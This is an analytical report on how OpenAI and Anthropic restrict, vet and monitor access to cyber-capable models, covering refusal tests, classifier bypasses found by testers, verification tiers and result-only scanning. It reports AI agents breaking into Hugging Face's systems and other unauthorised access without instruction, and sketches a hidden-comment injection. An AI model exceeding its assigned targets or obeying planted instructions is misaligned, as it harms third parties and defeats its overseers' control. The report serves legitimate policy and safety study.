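| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Trained a variant of Sol to refuse less and to do certain tasks better | 95.0% |

Removing the classifiers changed the outcome of about one request in 200. Sol still did not complete 98% of the requests, so almost all the blocking for this kind of work came from its trained refusals. A customer who obtained Daybreak Blue to write exploits would have gained almost nothing.

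Daybreak Blue is still useful for work such as analysing malicious software, reviewing code and responding to incidents. Sol is more willing to help with these tasks than with the advanced requests in OpenAI's test, so the classifiers can be the main obstacle. OpenAI chose requests that Sol tends to decline because the test was designed to show how much less the new variant refuses. Some researchers find the tier too restrictive. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) cites complaints that the tier's limits leave defenders at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

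The test measures how willing a model is to answer requests, and presumably counts exploits that fail the same as exploits that work. OpenAI tested skill separately, with mixed results. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits, and at finding new flaws and judging how serious they were. Sol did better on another test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes writing shorter and less detailed reports. Sol also did better on a harder exploit test with a limit of 300 steps, although the gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600. OpenAI's account does not support Infosecurity Magazine's report that GPT-5.6-Cyber outperformed OpenAI's other models on every task.

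By November, the permissive variant had also become a more capable product. According to The Vanguard USA, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Cyber beats GPT-6 Astra, its general model, on most cybersecurity tasks "even when Astra does not refuse the request". Customers who pass the vetting for Daybreak Red therefore get a model that is more skilled and refuses less. This makes the tier more useful to defenders, but it also means that admitting the wrong customer would do more harm.

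### What a separate variant costs the seller

Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, run on the same weights, so the company avoids the cost of a separate variant. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two versions, Mythos 5.1 still refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models, but it helped with dual-use security tasks. Anthropic seems to rely more on classifiers to separate general users from vetted ones, while OpenAI relies more on trained refusals.

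If an attacker gets past Anthropic's classifiers, the model behind them will do a good deal of dual-use work, whereas the model behind OpenAI's classifiers refused nearly all the advanced requests in the August test. But OpenAI didn't design that test to measure how well those refusals withstand attempts to get around them, so it doesn't prove that they are a strong second barrier.

OpenAI also has the extra work of training a variant for each generation and then testing it, because training can change a model's capabilities as well as its refusals. It assessed GPT-5.6-Cyber separately under its Preparedness Framework and found it was still below the Critical level. GPT-6 Cyber reached customers in November, two months after Astra, whereas Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same day. Anyone who stole the weights of a permissive variant would also not have to remove the refusals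 first.

A model that refuses less can also be harder to keep within its limits. During a long task, it may attack a system that its user never asked it to touch, and OpenAI acknowledges that reduced safeguards increase this risk as well as the risk of misuse. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports OpenAI's results from a test of whether its models stay within their assigned limits. GPT-5.6-Cyber did so 94.49% of the time, so it strayed in about one case in 18. For GPT-6 Cyber, the figure was 99.93%, or about one failure in 1,400 cases. This suggests that OpenAI can train a model to refuse fewer tasks and still keep to its assigned targets, although one failure in 1,400 is a lot for a tool that many security teams run all day.

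OpenAI has since trained Astra so that its refusals can cover a broader range of dual-use requests for users flagged as potentially high risk, according to the model's *Safety overview* (2026). The adjustment it describes only makes the model stricter. If a similar control could reliably make the model more permissive for vetted customers, OpenAI could sell more of its permission tiers from one set of weights. But an attacker who triggered the permissive setting would have the product meant for vetted customers.

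A seller can also hold back a skill during training, so that no customer gets it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic did this with some abilities that could speed up AI development, such as improving the design of language models. The company kept them at roughly the level of Opus 5.5 and said that related skills, such as programming, did not get worse. Because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share the same weights, this restriction applies to vetted customers too. The method is therefore unsuitable for hacking or biology, where the seller wants some customers to have the full skill.

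### How well the blocks hold

The most serious failure would be a universal bypass, a technique that unlocks a whole class of blocked functions. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, inviting outsiders to look for ways past the safeguards. They found no universal bypass in more than 1,000 hours of testing. Another outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about cyberattacks, and the model complied with none of them, even when the partner used 30 publicly known bypass techniques.

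These results are encouraging, but 1,000 hours is not a long time. If testers like these found a universal bypass once every 330 hours on average, there would still be a 5% chance that they found none in 1,000 hours. So the bounty can't rule out a bypass that one equally skilled person would find in about eight weeks of full-time work, which a criminal group expecting a large ransom could easily afford.

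The testers' skill also matters. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, got further than the bounty hunters. Anthropic acknowledged at launch that AISI had made progress towards a universal bypass in a brief first round of testing. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reported that AISI then tested the final launch version, found a bypass for single requests within hours, and extended it to longer tasks after about two days. Trajectory Labs got past an earlier version of the safeguards after five days. Neither result was a universal bypass, but specialists evidently needed only days to make real progress.

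In the system card that reported these tests, Anthropic concluded that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Its stated aim is to make any remaining bypass slow and costly enough that it can detect and stop the attempt before anyone uses the technique on a large scale. That is realistic for a hosted model because an attacker has to keep sending requests to the company that is looking for the attack, and a bypass works only until the company notices and changes the safeguards. This approach offers less protection against an attacker who needs only one or two answers, as someone working on a biological weapon might.

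Soon after the launch, researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. Their report led to the US export controls of June. Anthropic argued that the technique had breached only the safety margin. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model could write the same demonstration. Judging by those results, the bypass gave attackers little they couldn't already get, though it showed that the blocks could fail.

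Anthropic proposed judging future bypasses by how much capability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into a real attack, and how easily others can find them. This is more informative than counting bypasses, since one universal bypass may matter more than a hundred trivial ones. But the seller benefits from low scores, so it helps that outsiders can test the same safeguards. Anthropic says that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested them in June and agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

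Later claims are harder to compare. At the end of June, Anthropic said nobody had found a universal bypass for Fable 5. In September, it said it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" bypass for Fable 5.1. A bypass could be serious without reaching critical severity, so the second statement does not necessarily mean that the safeguards held as well as before.

### What general users lose

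Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the product page for the restricted version of November 2026, compares the two versions on a range of tests. Most rows give a score for Fable 5.2 alone. Anthropic adds a score for Mythos 5.2 where the safeguards on Fable interfere with the task. The rows for restricted subjects, together with one for scientific research, are these:

| Test | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 |
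|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific research | 74.6% | 75.3% | Not given | 58.7% |
| Cybersecurity scenarios | Not given | 76.3% | 61.7% | 67.6% without safeguards |
| Rediscovering published software flaws | Not given | 89.6% | 78.3% | 81.3% without safeguards |
| Designing proteins | Not given | 85.1% | 79.1% | 82.6% without safeguards |

The blocks lower the model's score in general scientific work by 0.7 percentage points, which few users would notice. In programming, office work and the other fields where Anthropic gives only one score, they apparently don't measurably reduce performance. This fits the company's claim that most users get nearly the full model.

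The table shows how well the restricted product performs in cybersecurity and protein design, but not how much a general user loses. At launch, when Anthropic set Fable 5 to block requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8, the classifiers prevented any progress on the company's offensive hacking tests. With the fallback on, Opus 4.8 answers those requests. General users probably get better results than Opus 4.8's when looking for flaws in source code, because Anthropic has allowed them to use Fable for this since Fable 5.1. The table has no score for Fable 5.2, so a security firm can't use it to tell how much it would gain by applying for Mythos.

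A new Opus model is no longer a harmless fallback unless it has effective blocks of its own. With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 beat Mythos 5.1 on all three restricted tests, although Mythos 5.1 had been Anthropic's strongest restricted model only two months earlier. This may be why Fable 5.2 still passes cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 rather than a newer Opus model. If the main model keeps improving and the fallback stays the same, customers will lose more capability each time a false alarm sends their request to the fallback.

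### How Anthropic has narrowed the blocks

The first change after launch made the blocks stricter. In response to the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that stopped the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine programming and debugging. Closing the gap therefore inconvenienced ordinary programmers, although by Anthropic's account the gap had exposed nothing uniquely dangerous.

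In August, Anthropic relaxed the biology blocks. It rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate allowed from restricted content, and described harmless uses in more detail. After consulting experts inside and outside the company, it produced new training examples from these rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. In Anthropic's testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users could ask about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology with far fewer interruptions, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5.

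Fable 5.1 followed in September. Anthropic said that the model's classifiers raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch. The company also let all users search source code for vulnerabilities, a substantial concession given that in June it had cited vulnerability finding as an example of an ambiguous request its classifiers should block. But it kept a wide safety margin because the new model was better at hacking, and the model's classifiers still blocked requests more often than Opus 5's did. Greater capability can therefore offset some of the reduction in false alarms that better classifiers bring.

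Help Net Security reports a larger reduction in November. In early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If these two fields accounted for nearly all the blocks, roughly three-quarters of those on Fable 5.1 were in cybersecurity. If Fable 5.1 also used the August biology classifier, and people kept asking similar questions, biology blocks would have fallen to about 9% of their level at launch. Anthropic says that the safeguards are as robust as before, but the block figures can't confirm this, because a classifier that missed more attacks would also block less.

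With Fable 5.2, the classifiers still block penetration testing (authorised attacks that test a system's defences), exploit writing and most biology research. Anthropic has mostly reduced blocks for people who only touch on these subjects, such as patients, students and ordinary programmers, and not for professionals whose core work involves them. This makes commercial sense, since the blocks now drive away fewer general customers and fall more heavily on people who have a reason to apply for Mythos. The total number of blocks could therefore fall further without helping virologists or penetration testers.

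## How does a company decide who gets the restricted functions, and what does it watch afterwards?

Penetration testers and virologists whose work keeps getting blocked have to ask the seller to lift the restrictions, and the seller has to decide whether to believe what they say about themselves. In 2026, Anthropic began by choosing the organisations it wanted to have its strongest model and only later let others apply, while OpenAI took applications from individuals early on and added stricter tiers as its models got better at hacking. By the end of the year, both companies ran application schemes with several tiers.

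### Anthropic's list of partners

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, names 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to these partners and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. People who maintain open-source software could apply through a separate programme, but Anthropic chose the other participants.

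In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it chose them because a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had also received access.

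When a seller can handle only a few customers, it makes sense to choose the organisations where an attack could do the most harm. Their repairs to widely used software also protect small firms that would never be chosen. Large utilities and software makers are easy to identify and have a lot to lose if they are caught misusing the model. But an organisation where an attack could do great harm may still guard its own accounts poorly, so Anthropic required each new member to meet security requirements before getting access.

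A hand-picked list cannot grow very far, though. In the June announcement, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would likely need the most advanced cybersecurity tools. At that scale, even good checks let some attackers in. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 is an attacker and the checks catch 95% of attackers. The seller would probably admit no attackers from a pool of 200 applicants, but about ten from a pool of 200,000.

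### Anthropic's applications

Anthropic was already taking applications for its weaker models. Its Cyber Verification Program opened in mid-April, about a week after Glasswing, according to AppSec Santa (2026), a website about software security. At first it covered only the Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, the July version of the rules, allowed users approved through the programme to get blocks lifted on dual-use work, such as exploiting a vulnerability to test it, but not on activities with almost no defensive purpose, such as writing ransomware.

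On 6 October, Anthropic combined the two routes. It split the programme into three tiers, included Mythos 5.1 in all of them, and moved the Glasswing members into the top tier without making them reapply for current models. The table below compares these tiers, as the December version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes them, with the two that OpenAI introduced in August. A red team attacks an organisation's systems with permission, to find weaknesses before a real attacker does.

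| Tier | Who may apply | What the company asks for | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Proof of identity or business registration; a description of the security work | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming that reported flaws are real |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | The same, plus evidence of an established testing team or firm, and background checks on staff | Authorised penetration testing, exploit writing and offensive tools |
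| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authority to test critical systems; an account of what Red Team Access does not allow; a detailed review with the US government | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Proof of identity; legal attestations; an approved use | General models without the safeguards that screen cybersecurity requests |
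| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Individuals and organisations | The same, plus authorised work that needs advanced research, exploit writing or red teaming | Models trained for security work that refuse much less |

Anthropic forbids some things in every tier, including extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data, attacks that knock a service offline, and physical damage. It also forbids any request with a stated malicious purpose, but this rule will stop only attackers who state their purpose.

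A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. A smaller firm with neither must have been in business for at least a year, employ two testers with recognised certificates and supply a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough.

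These checks are good at exposing invented companies but less good at detecting bad intentions. A skilled criminal could find a flaw, report it properly and get the CVE credit. The background checks are meant to help with this, but the applicant's employer carries them out and Anthropic relies on the employer's word. Anthropic's staff can also turn down an application that looks wrong, even if the applicant matches one of the listed descriptions.

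Anthropic also considers who will benefit from the work. In the October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), it said it might refuse an organisation whose main business was not defensive, or one that a government could force to hand over its access. It was also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might pass the capabilities on or use them for something else. An honest security contractor could therefore be refused for reasons it cannot control.

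Biology has a separate scheme because approval for security work does not lift the biology blocks. Anthropic said in *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, that it had enrolled the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program, in partnership with the US government. Participants use Mythos 5.1 with safeguards meant for professional research and development. By late November, Anthropic was inviting life scientists to apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

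OpenAI has a similar scheme for biology. Applicants must prove their identity, their affiliation with an organisation and their authority to apply on its behalf, and their research purpose must fit the institution's mission. That last check has no real equivalent in cybersecurity. Unlike a catering company, a virology institute has an obvious reason to ask about viruses, but almost any company has computers to protect.

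### OpenAI's applications

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reports that in April the company planned to extend it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, with more thorough verification for more powerful functions. The top tier received GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant with fewer restrictions, which OpenAI at first limited to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

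By May, the top tier had GPT-5.5-Cyber. At the middle tier, meant for most defenders, OpenAI still blocked stealing passwords, hiding inside a network, deploying malicious software and exploiting other people's systems. In August, OpenAI reorganised the programme into Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue completed 2.0% of advanced requests and Red completed 95.0%, so OpenAI has more reason to be careful about who gets Red.

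OpenAI's published criteria are looser than Anthropic's. In its June rules, OpenAI said it would weigh an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That last criterion is harder to demonstrate than identity, because applicants can only guess how OpenAI will judge it. OpenAI also said that a large contract would not guarantee access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, so an attacker couldn't simply buy access.

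Anthropic gives individuals only its lowest tier, so a freelance penetration tester cannot get the exploit-writing functions in their own name. OpenAI accepts individuals for both Daybreak tiers. This difference matters to defenders because independent researchers find many software flaws. But an individual has no employer to run a background check or notice odd behaviour, so OpenAI has to control the account more closely.

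### Controls after approval

An attacker who steals an approved customer's login doesn't have to pass any checks. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* confirms that some of the misuse the company has seen involved stolen business credentials. Both companies therefore set rules for how approved customers log in.

From June, OpenAI required individuals with its most permissive models to turn on Advanced Account Security, a set of protections against account takeover. From 1 September, it required hardware security keys for every individual account in Daybreak. Attackers can steal an ordinary login code by phishing, which means setting up a fake login page and waiting for the victim to type the code into it. A hardware key is a small device that responds only to the genuine site, so the victim has no code to give away. Under the May rules, organisations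 could instead attest that their own login systems resist phishing.

Anthropic has a similar requirement and is also phasing out API keys, the long passwords that a customer's software uses to connect to the model. Programmers sometimes leave these keys in code that other people can read, and a thief can use a stolen key until it expires. Until 15 December, Defense Access customers may use keys that expire within seven days. After that, they must use a method without permanent keys. Customers in the two higher tiers must also use devices that the organisation controls, and must restrict what those devices can connect to.

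Most of these controls rest on attestation, a formal statement by the customer that they are in place. A careless company could attest to controls it hasn't put into practice. Attestation still has some value, since the customer learns what is required and will find it harder to plead ignorance after a theft. Anthropic can enforce other rules directly. If a Red Team or Specialized Access customer on its developer platform exceeds the user limit, all of that customer's workspaces lose the restricted functions until the number of users is back within the limit.

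The seller also limits whether customers can share the functions or use them on behalf of others. OpenAI's June rules banned customers from reselling trusted access or building it into anything outsiders could use. Anthropic's programme covers an organisation's own security by default, and work for clients needs separate approval. Without such limits, the vetted customer would in effect decide who else got the functions, and the seller would know nothing about those users.

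Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. It can therefore tolerate some mistakes in vetting if it notices the misuse in time. But a customer that has built its defences around the model could lose them at short notice because of a false alarm.

### Why banks objected to the monitoring

The seller needs records to notice misuse. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. A system that checks each request and then discards it could not connect these attempts. Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention rule with Fable 5 to detect such patterns.

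The rule affected businesses with zero data retention, under which the provider analyses requests and answers but doesn't store them. Banks, law firms and drug companies often need this because regulations or contracts limit who may see their information. If Anthropic kept their data, these businesses might have to tell all their customers and change contracts. The rule made no difference to consumers, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

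Anthropic tried to limit the intrusion. Its staff cannot read the stored conversations by default. A small group of reviewers can open them only through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and the system logs every access in a form that reviewers cannot alter. But for many regulated companies, the problem was that an outsider might see the data at all. A law firm that has promised to keep a client's documents confidential can't let an outsider read them, however careful that outsider is.

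In September, Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer stores the records in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys, and Anthropic's automated systems search them for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials. If the systems find something, they alert the customer, and nobody at Anthropic has to read the conversation. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storage. The Stack reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August.

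Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* pointed out that customers now have to provide the staff to handle alerts. A large bank can do that, and if someone has stolen one of its accounts, it has a strong reason to act quickly. The arrangement is weaker when the customer is misusing the model, because in a small firm the person who receives the alert may also have caused it. Anthropic did not say in its announcement what it would do if a customer ignored an alert.

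The bigger weakness for now is that Anthropic lets eligible customers use Fable with zero data retention until the new system is ready. This makes it harder for Anthropic to find attacks that unfold over several days. The system was still unavailable in late November, and Anthropic let eligible customers in the Cyber Verification Program keep zero retention for Mythos 5.2 as well, so they leave fewer records than the public even though they face fewer blocks.

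Amazon Bedrock, one of the cloud services that sell Claude, cannot yet support the human review of alerts that the Cyber Verification Program normally requires. Only customers exempt from data retention can therefore use the programme there to seek access to the restricted functions. Oddly, this excludes the customers whose traffic Anthropic could search for patterns.

The exempt customers are probably less likely than most to attack anyone, since many are regulated companies with security teams. Losing them would also hurt Anthropic's business most. Anthropic designed the new system with more than 100 of them, and its discussions included a quarter of the 100 largest US companies by revenue. Commercial pressure probably helps explain why Anthropic waived the requirement for months while it built an alternative, even though it had said it needed the records to detect the most sophisticated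 misuse.

### The launch of GPT-6 Astra

A company can release a model and its restricted functions on different schedules, as in OpenAI's launch of Astra. OpenAI had already delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks when it gave the model its Critical rating. It planned to sell Astra generally with strict safeguards, but to give Daybreak Blue customers the advanced cybersecurity functions only after the small group of testers had tried them.

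Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, reported that the testers included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme. An OpenAI spokesperson described them as people and organisations responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, but the company declined to name the organisations. For its most dangerous model yet, OpenAI had gone back to a chosen list of testers, similar to the one Anthropic drew up in April, although Anthropic had named its main partners.

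The delay gave OpenAI time to see how the testers used the functions and to adjust the safeguards before more people got access. OpenAI also strengthened the model's own refusals. In tests where OpenAI tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

That is a big improvement, but 8.5% is still too high to rely on refusals alone. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of getting through within eight tries. Real attempts aren't independent, since Astra may refuse some requests however the attacker words them, and the classifiers may catch others. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of high-risk users to include more context, which makes repeated attempts easier to notice.

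This caution put defenders outside the test group at a disadvantage. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to get in the way more than it ultimately intended, and warned that they might interrupt legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Security companies outside the group also had to wait for functions that competitors might already be using.

### Are the AI companies picking winners?

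Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* argued in June that cybersecurity companies, which had long competed on talent, data and infrastructure, now also competed on access to models. Axios reported that organisations had spent two months privately lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. It also noted that selective access lets the AI companies make money from dangerous functions while they consider going public.

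The timing of Anthropic's releases supports the criticism. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, had Mythos Preview in April. A competitor that Anthropic hadn't chosen had to wait until October to apply for direct access to a Mythos model through the Cyber Verification Program. The early members were supposed to use the model to secure important software, which is different from building products with it. But six months of experience with the strongest model available would have taught their engineers a great deal.

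Companies also advertise their approval. In *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence*, Lagonsin (2026) reported in August that the security company ArmorCode had joined Anthropic's programme, which then covered only the weaker models. Customers may read such news as an endorsement of a company's products, but approval shows only that the company met Anthropic's requirements for access.

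OpenAI and Anthropic both reply that they are trying to widen access. When OpenAI expanded its programme in April, its researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. Instead of choosing a few partners, OpenAI verified people's identities and monitored what they did. In August, Anthropic said in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that Glasswing had been meant to give defenders a head start before similar models reached attackers, and that it had always wanted to extend access as far as was safe.

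Published criteria are fairer than lobbying because a two-person testing firm with a CVE credit can now apply for Red Team Access on much the same terms as a large competitor, and it knows what to send. But the criteria still favour established firms. A new company with no CVE credit or accreditation has to wait until it is a year old. The top tier goes to organisations that can show authority to test critical infrastructure, which new companies rarely have. The AI companies also keep the final decision, and OpenAI's standard of strengthening the "ecosystem" leaves it a lot of room to choose the applicants it prefers.

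The published rules give outsiders few figures for judging whether the checks widen access. Neither company gives an approval rate, the number of applicants it has refused, or a breakdown by size or country. Anthropic publishes target response times but not actual ones. Its target was two business days in July and seven in October. By December, it had targets of two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, but none for Specialized Access. It said Red Team reviews were taking longer because of high demand.

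AppSec Santa describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon. That was in the programme's first weeks, when it covered weaker models, and people approved quickly are more likely to write about it than people still waiting. Even the two-day target is too slow for a company that discovers an intruder on its network and only then finds that the model won't help. Defenders need to apply in advance, and those with the staff to plan ahead are the most likely to do so.

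Rejected applicants have little recourse. In July, Anthropic said it expected to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake, and it offered an appeal form. Under the December rules, applicants can reapply after seven days, and those who apply for a higher tier but qualify only for a lower one get the lower one while the review continues. These provisions are useful, but in each case Anthropic reviews its own decision. Without figures on successful appeals, outsiders can't tell how often it reverses a rejection.

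### When nobody asked for the attack

All the checks described so far apply to the person making the request. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI hosting company, although nobody had told them to. Forlini reported that OpenAI didn't find out until a week later. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated.

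Vetting would not have prevented this break-in, because the customer was OpenAI itself. It had a legitimate reason to run the test, and its staff would have passed any identity check. The access controls did nothing to stop the attack, and they hindered the victim, Hugging Face. Frontier models refused to help its staff during the break-in, so they ended up using an open Chinese model.

Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. On 30 July, it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A vetted customer's agent could do the same without any malice on the customer's part, and the customer's certificates and security keys would not prevent it.

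OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the break-in, isolated its test systems more thoroughly and added monitoring. It then built a test based on the incident, which gave models very hard tasks and a tempting chance to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in in 56% of runs when OpenAI removed the safeguards it uses in its products. Astra never tried. This is good evidence that training can reduce this behaviour, but OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about, and future failures may be different.

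OpenAI also believes that the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the break-in. That may reassure Daybreak customers less, because they get the models with some of those safeguards removed. OpenAI advises them to run agents in isolated environments, specify which systems the agents may access, and use a mode of its coding tool Codex that checks risky actions before the agent carries them out. In August, it was "strongly encouraging" customers to use that mode but did not require it.

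With Astra, OpenAI added a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, watches its actions and can stop it. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may have to review a suspicious action before the agent continues, while a task run through the API stops altogether. The monitor will sometimes stop an agent that is doing what it should, and OpenAI warns that this can happen to long-running agents. A security team that leaves an agent searching its code overnight may find that it stopped soon after they left.

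## Can a company sell the results of a dangerous function without selling the function?

Anthropic and OpenAI offer vetted customers direct access to a restricted model. They also offer a narrower product, result-only access, in which the model does a fixed job and the customer receives only the output. For example, a hospital can get a list of the flaws in its software, with suggested repairs, without being able to prompt the model that found them.

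### How a Claude Security scan works

Claude Security is Anthropic's service for finding and repairing flaws in a company's own source code. Anthropic opened it to customers on its Enterprise plan in April 2026 and moved the scans to Mythos 5 on 21 August. These customers don't need approval under the Cyber Verification Program, according to the product page, Anthropic's *Claude Security*. The basic steps, which Anthropic's *Getting started with Claude Security* sets out, are these:

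1. An administrator connects the company's code. If the company keeps it on GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code, the administrator installs an Anthropic app there and chooses which repositories (collections of code) the app may read.
2. A user selects a repository, or part of one, and starts the scan.
3. Mythos reads the code, traces how data moves between files and looks for places where an attacker could interfere. It then reviews its own findings to weed out false alarms. This can take minutes or hours.
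4. The user receives a list of findings, each with a location, a severity rating, an explanation and a suggested fix.
5. The user opens a finding in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and works on the patch with a model that the company can already use. A person must review and approve every patch.

The customer can't prompt Mythos at any of these steps. Claude Security has a chat window for each project, but the chat runs on a model the customer's organisation already allows. Anthropic also offers a plug-in that scans code inside the customer's own systems, using only the models in the customer's account.

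### Why a result is safer than a prompt

Anthropic argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access to the model and can try to steer it towards harm. The company says the risk is "much lower" if users receive only a patch or a security alert.

This is plausible, because an attacker who has found a flaw still has to write a working exploit, get into the target and avoid being noticed. A customer with direct access can ask for help at each stage, while a Claude Security customer gets help only with finding the flaw. Attackers using a scan also have no request they can reword to try to get past the safeguards.

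The customer still supplies everything that Mythos reads, including the code, any documents about how the company runs it, and a threat model, which describes who might attack the system and how. Someone could hide instructions in a code comment to try to make Mythos put an exploit where the suggested fix should be. The fixed format makes this harder because Anthropic can check whether each part of a finding contains what it should. Anthropic says that it and its partners have checks to keep the model within its task in partners' products, and it presumably has similar checks here.

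The findings are more dangerous than Anthropic's examples of a patch or an alert suggest. According to the late-October version of Anthropic's help page *Use Claude Security*, each finding explains how an attacker would reach and exploit the flaw and what conditions the attack needs. A "Critical" rating means anyone on the network could exploit the flaw without logging in, and could read and change data. Programmers need this information to prioritize repairs. An attacker could use it to choose which flaw to attack first, then give the explanation to an open-weight model and ask it to write the exploit.

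### Does the customer own the code?

An attacker who submits someone else's code gets a list of ways to break into it. Anthropic's terms therefore allow customers to scan only code that they or their company own and have the rights to scan. This excludes other people's open-source projects, unless they are part of the company's own codebase.

The technical checks prove less than the terms require. For code on GitHub, Claude Security checks that each user's GitHub account belongs to the organisation where the administrator installed the app. In mid-October, Claude Security could scan only code on GitHub, according to that version of Anthropic's *Use Claude Security*. By the end of the month, customers could also connect code stored elsewhere by giving its address and an access token, which works like a password. Anthropic doesn't describe any separate proof of ownership.

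These checks can show that a customer has access to a repository, but not that it owns the code inside. An attacker could copy an open-source program, or code stolen from a company, into a private repository and scan it there. Either would break the terms, but the checks Anthropic describes would not prevent it.

A better check would be hard to design. Anthropic could compare each repository with publicly available code, but it would find matches for nearly every honest customer, because most commercial software contains open-source components. An attacker could hide a target program inside a small invented application, and stolen private code wouldn't match anything public.

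Anthropic has some information about who is using Claude Security. A customer needs an Enterprise plan and a premium seat for each user, so an attacker would have to set up a convincing company or take over a real account. Some direct customers of Mythos can keep zero data retention, but Claude Security doesn't offer it, so Anthropic may retain data to deal with violations. A criminal group could still subscribe through a front company, but it would leave records.

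Since September, Anthropic has also let anyone use Fable 5.1 to search source code for vulnerabilities. For an attacker with someone else's code, this is easier than getting an Enterprise contract, so weak ownership checks in Claude Security add less risk than they did in August. This is reassuring only to the extent that Anthropic was right to relax the blocks on Fable.

Proof of ownership would also not stop a thief who takes over a real customer's account. The thief could scan code that the customer does own, or read the findings already there. Companies can limit who sees a project, but they can also send findings automatically to other tools, such as the messaging service Slack, which gives a thief more places to find them.

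### Selling through security companies

Many organisations already pay a security company to protect them. In the second form of result-only access, the AI company gives the restricted model to that security company, which passes the results to its customers.

Anthropic announced in August that it was working with partners to build Mythos 5 into their products. Customers use an interface designed for one task and receive only its output, such as a list of suggested patches. Anthropic said this work was at an early stage and invited other security companies to register their interest.

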